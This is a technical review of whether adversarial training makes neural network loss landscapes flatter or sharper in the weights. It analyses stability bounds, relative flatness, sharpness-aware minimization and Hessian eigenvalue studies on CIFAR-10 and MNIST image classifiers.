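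The argument relies on algorithmic stability. If replacing one training example hardly changes the trained network, the network can't depend much on the peculiarities of its training set, so its error on new data should be close to its training error. On a smooth loss, two training runs whose data differ in one example stay close together when the steps are small enough. A jump of size η can push them apart even when they have almost the same weights and are processing an example that both training sets contain.

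Zhang and colleagues derive the following limit on the generalization gap for n training examples and T steps of stochastic gradient descent with decreasing step sizes:

gap ≤ 1/n + (2A² + nAη)T / (B(n − 1))

Here A limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and B is the smoothness constant. As n grows, the part with 2A² shrinks towards zero. The part with η approaches AηT/B, which doesn't depend on n. It grows with the number of steps T and, through η, with the perturbation bound. According to Zhang and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues concluded that this additional term contributes to robust overfitting.

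An upper limit that stays high allows overfitting but doesn't show that it happens. In Zhang and colleagues' version, η = 4βε + 2L_θ, where β limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes with the input and L_θ limits how fast the network's output changes with the weights. In standard training, where ε = 0, η is still 2L_θ, so the extra term remains and the limit doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial perturbation.

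Approximate smoothness also differs from the flatness of a minimum. The constants β and η apply to the whole region in which training takes place, so a flat solution and a sharp one from the same run get the same bound if they come after the same number of steps. If robust overfitting happens because late solutions are sharper than early ones, we can't detect that with this theory, only by measuring sharpness at the weights themselves.

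## When robustness to inputs implies flatness in the weights

There is a good argument that adversarial training flattens the clean loss, at least with respect to the first-layer weights. A change to those weights can have the same effect on the network's output as a change to the input, so a network that is robust to that input change must also be robust to the weight change.

### Swapping a weight change for an input change

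Write the network as h(Wx), where W is the first layer's weight matrix and h is everything after it. Change W to W + D. The layer now outputs Wx + Dx instead of Wx. If some input change d satisfies Wd = Dx, then

(W + D)x = W(x + d)

and the changed network treats x exactly as the original network treated x + d. The weight change D is the same for all examples, but each example has its own d.

Suppose that every one of these input changes lies within the perturbation bound ε. The original network's loss at x + d can't exceed its worst loss within the bound, so averaging over the training set gives

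clean loss at W + D ≤ adversarial loss at W

The inequality involves no approximation and holds for any loss function. Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side, so it limits the clean loss throughout a neighbourhood of the first-layer weights.

To see how large the neighbourhood is, take W = 2I (twice the identity matrix), inputs of length 10 and ε = 0.5. Then d = Dx/2. The spectral norm of D is the most it can stretch a vector of length 1, so the length of d is at most 5 times that norm. It therefore stays within ε if the spectral norm of D is at most 0.1. Since W has a spectral norm of 2, the first layer can change by up to 5%, which is also the ratio of ε to the input length.

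The neighbourhood is smaller if W stretches some directions much less than others. With W = diag(2, 0.02), the guarantee for arbitrary changes covers only spectral norms up to 0.001, or 0.05% of W. An identity that Petzka and colleagues use avoids this problem by considering only changes of the form D = WA:

W(x + Ax) = (W + WA)x

The matching input change is Ax for any W, so every A with a spectral norm up to 0.05 is safe. Rescaling doesn't undermine this, because if W grows tenfold and the next layer shrinks tenfold, the permitted D grows tenfold too.

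The inequality also limits curvature over a finite distance. Let L be the clean loss and G the amount by which the adversarial loss exceeds it at W. If D is a permitted change, so is −D, and adding the two cancels the slope that the clean loss usually has at adversarially trained weights. For a change of length r,

[L(W + D) + L(W − D) − 2L(W)] / r² ≤ 2G / r²

At r = 0.1, the bound is 20 if G = 0.1 and 200 if G = 1. The left side becomes a second derivative only as r shrinks to zero, but the right side then grows without limit. The argument therefore doesn't bound the Hessian eigenvalues at W itself.

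### Limits of the argument

A matching input change exists only if W can produce Dx from some input. This is a serious restriction when a layer has more outputs than inputs, as many first layers do. In a typical residual network for CIFAR-10, the first layer maps each patch of 27 numbers (3 × 3 pixels in three colours) to 64 outputs. The possible outputs at any one position therefore span at most 27 of the 64 dimensions, and most changes to the filters push the output outside that subspace.

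Such changes can be very harmful even in a robust network. Suppose the first layer copies a single input x into two units a and b, and the rest of the network computes a + 100(a − b). Both first-layer weights are 1, so a = b and the output is x. For x = 1 with target 1, moving the input to 1.01 gives an output of 1.01 and a squared loss of 0.0001. Keeping the input at 1 and moving the weights to 1.01 and 0.99 gives an output of 3.01 and a loss of 4.04. No change to the input can make a and b differ, so robustness to inputs doesn't protect against this change to the weights.

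Layers after the first have a similar problem. For a later layer V acting on features φ(x), a weight change D corresponds to a feature change e with Ve = Dφ(x). But attacks on the input can reach only the feature vectors that nearby inputs produce, and φ(x) + e may not be one of them.

The inequality is also weak when the adversarial loss is far above the clean loss, as it usually is. It also holds for error rates. For the wider network of Mądry and colleagues, it does not rule out a drop in clean accuracy from 87.3% to 45.8%, the network's accuracy against a twenty-step PGD attack, under a weight change it covers. The drop could be even larger, because PGD can miss the worst input.

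The argument also doesn't show that standard training ends at sharper weights. A standard network usually has a huge adversarial loss, so the upper limit is too high to be useful, but the loss may never get near it. For a single example, the exchange also works in reverse, because an attack d has the same effect as the weight change D = Wd xᵀ/‖x‖². But the attacker can choose a different d for each input, while the same weight change applies to the whole training set.

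A network can be vulnerable to attacks on its inputs and still have an average loss that is fairly flat in its weights. For example, let W = 2I again, and let x₁ = (10, 0) and x₂ = (10, 0.1) have different labels, with the decision boundary between them. The attack (0, 0.5) pushes x₁ across the boundary, and (0, −0.5) pushes x₂ across. A weight change D with a spectral norm of about 0.1 can reproduce either attack alone. Reproducing both at once takes a norm of about 20, because D has to move two nearly identical inputs in opposite directions.

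The inequality bounds the clean loss, not the adversarial loss at the same ε. If an attacker perturbs the input by δ after the weights change, the changed network gives the same output on x + δ as the original gives on x + δ + d, where Wd = D(x + δ). In the example with W = 2I and a weight change of 0.1, δ has length up to 0.5 and d has length up to 0.525. Bounding the adversarial loss would therefore require robustness to perturbations of length up to 1.025, about twice the bound used in training. The argument does cover attacks weaker than those used in training, but over a smaller range of weight changes. For attacks of length 0.4, it holds for weight changes up to about 0.019, a fifth of the range for the clean loss.

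Muthukumar and Sulam (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of sparse local Lipschitz predictors*, use separate constants in their generalization theory for a model's sensitivity to its inputs, its sensitivity to its parameters, and its sensitivity to its parameters on corrupted inputs. The last two constants can differ because a corrupted input may lie outside the original input domain.

### Relative flatness

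Relative flatness extends this exchange to later layers. If we replace x in the identity above with a layer's features φ(x), changing the features by Aφ(x) has the same effect as changing the weights by wA, where w is the matrix that acts on the features. The first-layer case is φ(x) = x.

For one layer, the measure is

κ = Σ over s, s′ of ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ · trace(H_s,s′)

Here w_s is row s of the weight matrix, and H_s,s′ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights in rows s and s′. A small κ means a flat loss.

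The formula comes from averaging over random feature changes. Let A be a random orthogonal matrix, which turns a vector without changing its length, and let δ be small. The change δAφ(x) then has a fraction δ of the features' own length and points in a random direction. For a layer with m features, Petzka and colleagues prove that such changes raise the average loss by

δ²κ/(2m)

plus terms of order δ³. The proof assumes a local minimum, but the slope of the loss would cancel in this average anyway, because A and −A are equally likely. The formula can therefore also describe the clean loss at adversarially trained weights, where the clean loss isn't at a minimum.

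The two-weight ReLU network from the rescaling objection shows why κ is easier to compare across networks than raw sharpness. For the second weight v, κ = v² · 2u², which is 2 both at u = v = 1 and at u = 10, v = 0.1, although the largest Hessian eigenvalue differs fiftyfold between the two. In least squares, the raw weight Hessian depends only on the data, but κ is a constant times ‖w‖², so it falls when the weights shrink, as the input curvature does.

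In this sense robustness and flatness are nearly equivalent, but this is robustness to random changes in one layer's features, whereas adversarial training protects against the worst changes to the input. The two kinds of robustness are most similar in the first layer, but even there the worst change can do far more damage than a random one.

Petzka's group computed κ at 110 minima of a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with different batch sizes, learning rates, optimizers and initial weights. κ correlated more strongly with the generalization gap than the Hessian trace, the size of the weights and two other measures did. In synthetic data, the correlation disappeared when labels varied near the training examples. Both results concern ordinary generalization, not generalization under attack.

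Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, derive a similar measure for the adversarial loss. For each layer they multiply the squared size of the weights by the Hessian trace and take the square root, then add up the layers. They start from a bound on the robust generalization gap for a network with random noise in its weights. One term in the bound grows with the size of the weights and shrinks as noise is added. Another grows with both the trace and the noise. Choosing the noise level in each layer that minimizes the bound gives the square root of the product of weight size squared and trace.

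This derivation suggests that curvature and weight size should be judged together, but it doesn't show that adversarial training reduces their product. Xu and Zhang also drop a term from the bound, arguing that it tends to move with the terms they keep, so a low index alone doesn't guarantee a small gap.

### Do flat weights make a network robust?

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, take up the reverse question and conclude that flatness gives local protection only. They use a simpler version of κ, the squared size of the weights times the trace of their Hessian, and call it relative sharpness. For the final weight matrix and the cross-entropy loss on one example, it has an exact formula:

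κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ(x)‖²

where pⱼ is the probability that the network assigns to class j. With two classes, the sum over j is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.02 when it gives one class 99%, which is the effect of confidence that Granziol described. The true label doesn't appear in the formula, so a confident mistake has the same curvature as a confident correct answer.

From κ they derive a limit on the damage from an attack. An input change of Euclidean length δ changes the features by a limited amount, the identity above converts this into a weight change, and a Taylor expansion bounds the resulting rise in loss:

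rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ/(2r²) + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

Here L limits how fast the features change with the input, r is the smallest length of the feature vectors, k is the number of classes and m is the number of features. The inputs have length at most 1.

The second part of the limit doesn't shrink as the loss gets flatter. For example, with ten classes, 512 features, r = 1 and a tolerated rise in loss of 0.5, we calculate that the formula guarantees robustness only up to δ = 0.13 if L = 1, and up to δ = 0.0013 if L = 10, even when κ = 0. Deep networks often have large values of L, and Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight guarantee.

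Like the theorem by Yamada and colleagues, the bound assumes that the gradient is zero on each individual example. This can't happen with cross-entropy and finite weights, because the probability of the correct label never reaches exactly 1. The Taylor expansion contains a gradient term, which can be larger than the curvature term for small changes. The bound is therefore weak as a general guarantee, but it correctly shows that flat weights don't control how strongly the features respond to the input or what happens farther away.

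The experiments support the second point more convincingly. Walter's group trained four kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), then multiplied the final weight matrix by a factor s between 0.25 and 50. A larger s flattens the loss around correctly classified inputs. As s grew, a weak attack with a Euclidean bound of 0.025 raised the loss less and less. At s = 50, the loss along an attack stayed almost constant up to a certain distance and then rose sharply.

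A two-class calculation shows why. Suppose an attack lowers the network's margin from 2 to 1 and then to −1, where the network makes a mistake. The loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31 and then to 1.31. Multiplying all scores by ten keeps the loss below 0.0001 at the first two points and raises it to 10.0 at the third. The loss is now much flatter around the original input, but the mistake occurs at the same distance from that input.

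Walter's group also attacked a standard network using ten PGD steps and a bound of 8/255. Accuracy under attack was 0% at s = 1 and 93% at s = 100, which matches the accuracy on clean images. Scaling had not made the network more robust, since the adversarial inputs found at s = 1 fooled the scaled networks every time. Rounding probably explains why the attack failed. Scaling a two-class network's scores changes the size of the input gradient but not its sign, and PGD with a per-pixel bound uses only the sign. But once the gradient is so small that the computer stores it as zero, PGD has no sign to use. Flatness that comes from confidence can therefore make a vulnerable network look robust.

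### Adversarial inputs in flat regions

The same group had already reported that strong attacks end in flat regions. In *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), they recorded relative sharpness at each step of a ten-step PGD attack with a bound of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, sharpness rose until about the third step and then fell almost to zero, while the loss kept rising. The peak occurs near the decision boundary, where the network is least certain. Beyond it, the network becomes confident in the wrong answer, and the formula for κ gives a small value again.

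"Flat" here means low curvature, and the loss can still have a steep slope. If a two-class network misclassifies an input with a margin of −20, the second derivative with respect to the margin is about 0.000000002, but the slope is almost exactly −1. Increasing the final weights by 1% moves the margin to −20.2 and raises the loss by 0.2. Walter's group write that gradients nearly vanish in these regions. For the loss on the true label, that holds only where the network is confident and correct. The adversarial inputs therefore don't sit at flat minima in the usual sense, but they show that low curvature at a point doesn't indicate a correct answer.

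In the 2024 experiments, Walter and colleagues also trained wide residual networks adversarially with bounds from 1/255 to 8/255 and attacked them with a bound of 12/255. For networks trained with small bounds, sharpness rose and fell as before, but later in the attack. For networks trained with bounds above 5/255, the attack stayed in the sharp region, but a longer attack with a bound of 24/255 reached the flat region. Walter and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes the loss sharper around the samples and moves the flat, misclassified region farther away.

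In the later paper, the low-loss region around the inputs of one adversarially trained ResNet-18 was roughly 20 times as wide as in the standard network, but the trace of the final layer's Hessian was higher, at 1.0 compared with 0.6. Adversarial training had made the network much more robust to input changes without making the clean loss flatter in the final layer. Walter and colleagues attribute the higher trace mainly to the network's lower confidence. The result is compatible with the first-layer argument, which doesn't apply to the final layer and limits the loss over a finite distance rather than the curvature at a point.

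### Training directly for flat weights

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) offers a more direct test of whether flat weights bring robustness. Foret and colleagues introduced it in 2020 to improve accuracy on clean data. SAM looks for weights that keep the clean loss low even after the worst small change to the weights themselves:

minimize over w: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v)

Each update works as follows.

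1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current weights.
2. Move the weights a distance ρ uphill along the gradient.
3. Compute the gradient again at the new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them with the second gradient.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training* that the two methods are formally parallel. At a linear layer, an input perturbation δ changes the output from Wx to Wx + Wδ, and a weight perturbation D changes it to Wx + Dx. A network that withstands one kind of change in the layer's output may also withstand the other.

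The parallel is weaker in practice. Adversarial training finds a separate perturbation for each input, while SAM usually computes one weight perturbation for a whole batch. As the two-input example showed, one weight change can't easily reproduce many different attacks. SAM also perturbs every layer, so some of its weight changes don't correspond to any input change.

To compare the two methods mathematically, Zhang and colleagues analyse a linear classifier with one reliable feature and n weak ones. The reliable feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p, and a small perturbation can't change its sign. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η plus random noise of variance 1, so a small perturbation can cancel its signal. They measure robustness by R, the weight on the reliable feature divided by the sum of the other weights. The three methods give

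standard training: R₀ = ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2nη)

adversarial training: R₀ · η/(η − ε)

SAM: about R₀ · (1 + 2ρ²/3)

Both methods shift weight toward the reliable feature. With η = 0.1, adversarial training with ε = 0.05 doubles R, while SAM with ρ = 0.05 raises it by only 0.17%. By the approximate formula, SAM would need ρ of about 1.22 to double R, which is far too large for a formula that assumes a small ρ. Input and weight perturbations have different units, so comparing them at equal size means little. The theorem shows how weight perturbations can favour robust features in one simple model, but Zhang's group acknowledge that the result doesn't carry over directly to networks with several layers.

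Their experiments found limited gains. The table gives an 18-layer residual network's accuracy on clean images and under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 32/255. SAM used ρ = 0.4.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (stochastic gradient descent) | 94.5% | 31.7% | 76.5% | 11.4% |
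| SAM | 94.7% | 51.8% | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, per-pixel bound 8/255 | 84.5% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial, Euclidean bound 128/255 | 89.2% | 84.8% | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM improved accuracy under attack by 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 14 on CIFAR-100 without losing clean accuracy. This closed 38% of the gap to the better of the two adversarially trained networks on CIFAR-10 and 30% on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 2.5% to 10.3%, while the better adversarially trained network reached 32.8%. The paper's opening comparison makes the CIFAR-100 gain look larger because its baseline is a network trained with the Adam optimizer, which got only 3.4% right under attack.

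The attacks were also much weaker than is usual in this literature. The Euclidean bound of 32/255 was a quarter of the bound used to train the network in the last row, and the per-pixel tests used a bound of 1/255 instead of 8/255. These results therefore don't show how SAM would do against attacks of the usual strength. Small differences between SAM settings deserve little weight, since the paper gives two figures, 47.8% and 57.8%, for what appears to be the same test with ρ = 0.3.

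Even very weak adversarial training gave much more robustness than SAM. On CIFAR-100, training with a per-pixel bound of only 1/255 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 58.6% and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4 points compared with standard training. Zhang's group recommend SAM when clean accuracy matters more than robustness, which fits these figures, but they don't claim that SAM can replace adversarial training in general.

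SAM's gains under attack don't consistently extend to other changes in the input. On images with common corruptions such as fog and snow, SAM with ρ = 0.3 got 32.6% right, compared with 34.9% for standard training, though two variants of SAM did slightly better than standard training. It's also unclear how much of the gain under attack comes from flatness, because SAM changes which features a network learns as well as the curvature around its weights.

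Walter's group cite an earlier version of the SAM work as evidence that flatness-seeking training can improve robustness. Their account suggests that the improvement is limited because a training method can lower the curvature of the clean loss by making the network more confident on its training data, without making its features less sensitive to the input. They propose measuring the two effects separately, which would require a definition of flatness that excludes the classifier's confidence.

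## Hessian measurements on trained networks

Deep networks have no exact formula for the worst input, so evidence about the curvature of their loss has to come from measurements at the trained weights. Four studies made such measurements. Yao and colleagues found smaller Hessian eigenvalues after adversarial training, but the other three groups found a sharper loss.

### Computing the leading eigenvalues

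A network with ten million weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁴ entries. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvalues without computing any of them individually, because it only needs the product of H with a vector v. If g is the gradient of the loss and v is held constant, then

Hv = ∇_w (g · v)

One backpropagation gives g, and a second one, through the single number g · v, gives Hv. The method works as follows.

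1. Draw a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Compute Hv.
3. Record vᵀHv as the current estimate of the eigenvalue.
4. Replace v with Hv, scaled to length 1.
5. Repeat from the computation of Hv until the estimate settles.

Each multiplication by H scales v's component along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so v gradually turns toward the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. If H has eigenvalues 4 and 1 and v starts halfway between the two eigenvectors, the successive estimates of the largest eigenvalue are 2.5, 3.82, 3.99 and 3.999. Convergence is slower when the largest eigenvalues are close together. To find the next eigenvalue, one repeats the procedure, at each step removing v's component along the eigenvector already found. Yao and colleagues computed each of their 20 eigenvalues to a relative error of 0.01%.

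The inputs used to compute g determine which Hessian the method measures. Clean images give the Hessian of the clean loss, and stored adversarial images give the fixed-example Hessian. The method finds the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which can be negative if the weights aren't at a minimum.

For a classifier with cross-entropy loss, the Hessian has two parts. Let s be the network's scores for the classes, J the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the weights, and p the predicted probabilities. Let yⱼ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. On one example,

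H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ) ∇²_w sⱼ

Only the sum over classes can produce negative curvature, not the part with J. Both parts shrink towards zero as the predicted probability of the correct class approaches 1, unless the derivatives of the scores grow fast enough to compensate. Granziol described this confidence effect, which matters for every measurement below.

### Lower eigenvalues after a few adversarial epochs

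Yao and colleagues are the main source for the claim that adversarial training finds flatter minima. They first trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and a slightly larger one on CIFAR-10 normally for 100 epochs. They then trained adversarially for 5 more epochs on MNIST with ε = 0.1 and 10 more on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.02 (about 5/255). They did this with each of five attacks: FGSM, a ten-step version of FGSM, a gradient attack with a Euclidean bound, and two attacks that also use the input Hessian.

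Adversarial training lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on clean test images from 79.5% to between 63.5% and 74.3% across five adversarially trained versions. On MNIST, clean accuracy barely changed, from 99.3% to between 98.7% and 99.5%. Training on FGSM images raised the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on FGSM test images from 15.3% to 63.1%. That gain is probably overstated, because Yao and colleagues built the test attacks against the original network and then used the same images to test all the others. An attack aimed at the adversarially trained network itself would usually reduce its accuracy more.

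The top 20 eigenvalues of the weight Hessian were noticeably smaller after adversarial training, whether computed on the whole training set, on 320 random training images or on a single image. The spectra appear only as plots, so the reduction is hard to quantify. Plots of the loss also show less curvature around the adversarially trained weights than around the original ones, both along the leading eigenvector and along the straight line between the two sets of weights.

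Yao and colleagues don't state explicitly which loss these spectra describe. In a caption, they note that the image used for the single-image MNIST spectrum came from the clean training data. For CIFAR-10 they mention only the training dataset. The clean training loss is the most natural reading in both cases. A network with standard training should be more certain about clean training images than an adversarially trained one, and by the formula above this should make the standard network look flatter. If the spectra do describe the clean loss, Yao and colleagues got their result despite the confidence effect.

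A less favourable explanation is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. The original training started at a rate of 0.01 and halved it every five epochs, reaching about 0.00000002 in the last five. The learning rates over these 100 epochs add up to the same total as only 10 epochs at 0.01. Adversarial training restarted the rate at 0.01, which added half as much again to this total on MNIST and three quarters as much on CIFAR-10, where the rate halved once after five epochs.

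The adversarially trained networks therefore saw adversarial inputs and also received a lot of extra training at a high learning rate, which by itself can move a network out of sharp regions. Yao and colleagues don't describe a control that restarts the learning rate in the same way but continues training on clean images. Without one, the experiment can't show that the adversarial inputs caused the flattening.

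The original weights may also not have been at a minimum. Yao and colleagues report that the original MNIST network had converged to a saddle point, where the loss curves down in some directions. On single images, they found both positive and negative curvature, and a non-zero gradient. In the two-part formula, negative curvature can only come from the sum over classes, so it requires an image that the network doesn't yet predict with certainty. At a point that isn't a minimum, the largest eigenvalue is still well defined, but it doesn't measure the sharpness of a minimum.

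### The link to large batches

Most of the numerical eigenvalues Yao and colleagues report come from standard training with different batch sizes, which they use as a second argument for flatness. On CIFAR-10, large batches raised the top eigenvalue and made the network less robust. Under FGSM with ε = 0.02, the network trained with batches of 16 classified 48% of training images correctly, compared with 4% for batches of 2,048. On MNIST, the top eigenvalue rose from 0.49 with batches of 64 to 44.30 with batches of 2,048, while accuracy under FGSM with ε = 0.2 fell from 53% to 19%.

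These results link sharp weights to weak robustness in networks trained without adversarial inputs, so they are not direct evidence about the effects of adversarial training. Batch size also changes the number of updates and the noise in each one, and either could affect robustness independently of curvature.

Adversarial training helped large-batch training in a preliminary test. With all 50,000 training images in one batch, clean test accuracy was 55.2% after standard training and 71.2% after adversarial training. With batches of 8,000, it was 75.6% and 76.1%. Yao and colleagues suggest that adversarial training could steer large-batch training away from sharp minima, but they call for more extensive tests before claiming that it works better than other methods.

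The same experiments show that curvature measured on training images can't be compared with curvature measured on test images, even for the same weights. With batches of 16, the top eigenvalue was 0.64 on the CIFAR-10 training images and 32.78 on the test images. With batches of 2,048, it was 80.18 on the training images and 3,769 on the test images. Across the eight batch sizes, the test value was between 46 and 103 times the training value. The likely reason is that a network with 100% training accuracy is nearly certain about the training images but still wrong about a fifth of the test images.

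Yao and colleagues warn that "in general there is no correlation" between the weight Hessian and robustness to input changes, and support this with their least-squares example. The correlation they report is an empirical finding about the networks they tested.

### Curvature in input space

Adversarial training acts on the loss as a function of the input much more directly. If k is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and K is the input Hessian, a small perturbation δ raises the loss by about

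kᵀδ + ½δᵀKδ

Adversarial training minimizes the clean loss plus the largest increase in loss that an input perturbation within the bound can cause, so it penalizes both steep slopes and high curvature in input space.

Low input curvature at a point doesn't guarantee robustness. A second CIFAR-10 network that Yao and colleagues trained in the standard way shows this more clearly than their first. The largest eigenvalue of its input Hessian, averaged over training images, was 12.10 when the network was trained with batches of 256 and 0.145 with batches of 2,048, a reduction by a factor of 83. Yet under FGSM with ε = 0.02, the large-batch network classified only 18% of training images correctly, against 57% for the small-batch network. On test images, the large-batch network again had lower input curvature (260 against 704) and lower accuracy under attack (16% against 38%). These networks all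 had standard training, so the figures don't measure how far adversarial training reduces input curvature.

Part of the explanation is that networks with ReLU activations are made of linear pieces. Yao and colleagues prove that for such a network with cross-entropy loss, the input Hessian is

K = Jₓᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Jₓ

wherever it exists, where Jₓ contains the derivatives of the scores with respect to the input. The sum over classes in the formula for the weight Hessian has no counterpart here, because within each linear piece the scores have no second derivative with respect to the input. The loss therefore never curves downwards within a piece, and with ten classes it can curve in at most ten of the 3,072 input directions of a CIFAR-10 image. But an attack can cross many boundaries between pieces, and at each boundary the slope can change abruptly. The Hessian at the starting point contains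 no information about those changes.

Because the formula also includes the confidence factor, a network that is almost certain about a training image has an input curvature close to zero at that image, even if the image lies very near a decision boundary. Yao and colleagues suggest that large-batch networks may have less stable decision boundaries, so that a small perturbation is enough to cross them. This would be compatible with low curvature at the original image.

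### Three reports of sharper weights

Prabhu, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Through Loss Landscape Geometries*, expected adversarial training to flatten the loss and found the reverse. They trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 until it converged, then added one precomputed adversarial version of each training image to the training set and trained the network for another 200 epochs. They did this separately for FGSM, PGD and stAdv, an attack that shifts the positions of pixels instead of changing their brightness. They plotted the loss over a plane through the final weights, using filter normalization.

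The network with standard training had the smoothest surface. The FGSM network had the sharpest, followed by the PGD network and then the stAdv network. The attacks rank in the same order by how much they changed the images, though with three networks this could easily be a coincidence. On a scale where 0 means two images have identical structure, the average difference from the original was 0.049 for FGSM, 0.008 for PGD and 0.003 for stAdv.

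Prabhu and colleagues computed the adversarial images once and reused them for all 200 epochs, whereas adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues searches for new worst-case inputs at every step. With a fixed set, the network could learn those particular images without becoming robust in general. The accuracy figures suggest this happened with FGSM. The FGSM-trained network classified 75.2% of FGSM test images correctly at a bound of 8/255, but only 12.1% under PGD at a stated bound of 1/255 and none under stAdv. Training on stored PGD images worked better, with 51.2% accuracy under PGD, but clean accuracy fell from 92.6% to 87.3%.

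The plots are also hard to interpret, because the paper doesn't clearly state which loss they show or whether the images come from the training or test set. Prabhu and colleagues warn that starting from a trained network may have led to sharper minima, and they call for experiments with networks trained from scratch. On its own, their result is weak evidence about adversarial training.

Liu and colleagues ran such experiments a year later, and their measurements are the best on this side of the dispute. They trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs from random initial weights, with ε = 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and ten PGD steps per update. They computed the top 20 eigenvalues of the Hessian of each network's own adversarial training loss by the same power-iteration method as Yao and colleagues, so the algorithm can't explain the disagreement. The eigenvalues rose consistently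 with ε, both in this network and in a smaller one trained on MNIST with bounds up to 0.4. Plots along the two leading eigenvectors showed that the loss also rose more steeply over a finite distance at larger ε. Like Yao and colleagues, they reported the eigenvalues only in plots.

A loss with larger values may have larger second derivatives. Liu and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing the eigenvalues by the average adversarial loss over ten random settings of the weights. The normalized eigenvalues still rose with ε.

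Dividing each spectrum by the average loss at random weights barely changes the comparison, because those losses were nearly equal: 2.3034 at ε = 0 and 2.3071 at ε = 8/255, a difference of 0.16%. Both are close to ln 10 = 2.3026, the loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability. A randomly initialized network's output barely changes with its input, so an attack can't raise its loss by much.

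The relevant losses are those at the trained weights, where the networks differ much more than at initialization. Liu and colleagues plot the training loss for each ε and conclude that its magnitude is similar throughout, but they also note that it covers a smaller range during training when ε is larger. Since all the networks start near 2.3, a smaller range means a higher final loss. The network with ε = 0 ends with almost no training loss, which alone should give it a small Hessian.

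Liu and colleagues also recorded the size of the gradient during the last 2,000 updates. It was almost zero at ε = 0 and grew with ε, which they attribute to jumps in the gradient of the adversarial loss. An imperfect fit would have a similar effect, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss on each example is proportional to the errors pⱼ − yⱼ, and these contributions don't fully cancel in the small batches used for the measurements. Either way, the network trained with a large ε had not settled at a point by the end of training, so its eigenvalues describe a region that it kept crossing.

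Yamada and colleagues found the same trend in an 18-layer residual network, although they computed Hessian eigenvalues only for logistic regression. For the residual networks, they plotted the adversarial loss along filter-normalized random directions, using the ε each network was trained with. On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the curves became steeper as ε rose from 0 to 16/255.

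Their accuracy figures show that the networks being compared fit their training data very unequally. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with ε = 0 classified 99.0% of its training images correctly, while those trained with ε = 8/255 and ε = 16/255 classified only 63.8% and 47.6% of their adversarial training images correctly. On SVHN, the corresponding figures were 100%, 71.0% and 60.9%.

### Adversarial inputs along the sharpest direction

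Hessian eigenvalues computed with the adversarial inputs held fixed omit the curvature that arises because the worst-case input changes with the weights. Feng and Paudice list Liu and colleagues among the groups that compute the Hessian this way. A test by Liu and colleagues indicates where the omission matters most.

They moved the trained weights a distance a in a direction v and the same distance in the opposite direction, ran PGD again at both points, and measured the cosine similarity between the two perturbations of each training image. This is 1 if the perturbations point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. Because PGD starts from a random point, they averaged the results over four runs.

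In random directions, the perturbations stayed very similar and the error rate under attack hardly changed. Along the leading eigenvector, they were much less similar and the error rate rose sharply with a. Networks trained on MNIST behaved the same way.

Suppose PGD has pushed every pixel to one end of its permitted range. If a fraction q of the pixels then switch to the other end, the cosine similarity is 1 − 2q. A similarity of 0.8 means one pixel in ten has switched, and a similarity of 0 means half have.

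At ε = 0, the fixed-example Hessian is the true one because there are no adversarial inputs to change with the weights. At larger ε it omits some curvature, and the test suggests that it omits the most in the sharpest direction. If PGD comes close to finding the worst inputs, the true increase in sharpness between ε = 0 and ε = 8/255 is therefore at least as large as the one Liu and colleagues measured.

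The test is weaker evidence that adversarial inputs change abruptly and make the loss non-smooth, which Liu and colleagues say it confirms. Moving the weights along the leading eigenvector changes the network's outputs far more than moving them the same distance in a random direction, so the worst inputs should change more even if they move smoothly. A fairer test would choose the two distances so that the loss rises equally in both directions. Detecting a jump would require showing that the similarity stays below its starting level as the distance a shrinks to zero, after allowing for PGD's random starting points. The result therefore doesn't resolve Kanai and colleagues' objection that the inequality allows jumps but doesn't prove that they occur.

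### Differences that could reverse the sign

The four studies differ in nearly every choice that affects a flatness measurement.

| | Yao and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Yamada and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Smaller top-20 eigenvalues | Sharper plots | Larger top-20 eigenvalues | Sharper plots |
| Loss measured | Clean for single MNIST images, unclear for CIFAR-10 | Unclear | Each network's own training loss | Adversarial loss at each network's own ε |
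| Data split | Training | Unclear | Training | Unclear |
| ε on CIFAR-10 | 0.02 (about 5/255) | 8/255 for FGSM, 1/255 for PGD | 0, 2/255, 4/255, 8/255 | 0 to 16/255 |
| Procedure | Fine-tuning for 10 epochs, new adversarial inputs at each step | Fine-tuning for 200 epochs, stored adversarial inputs | Training from scratch | Training from scratch |
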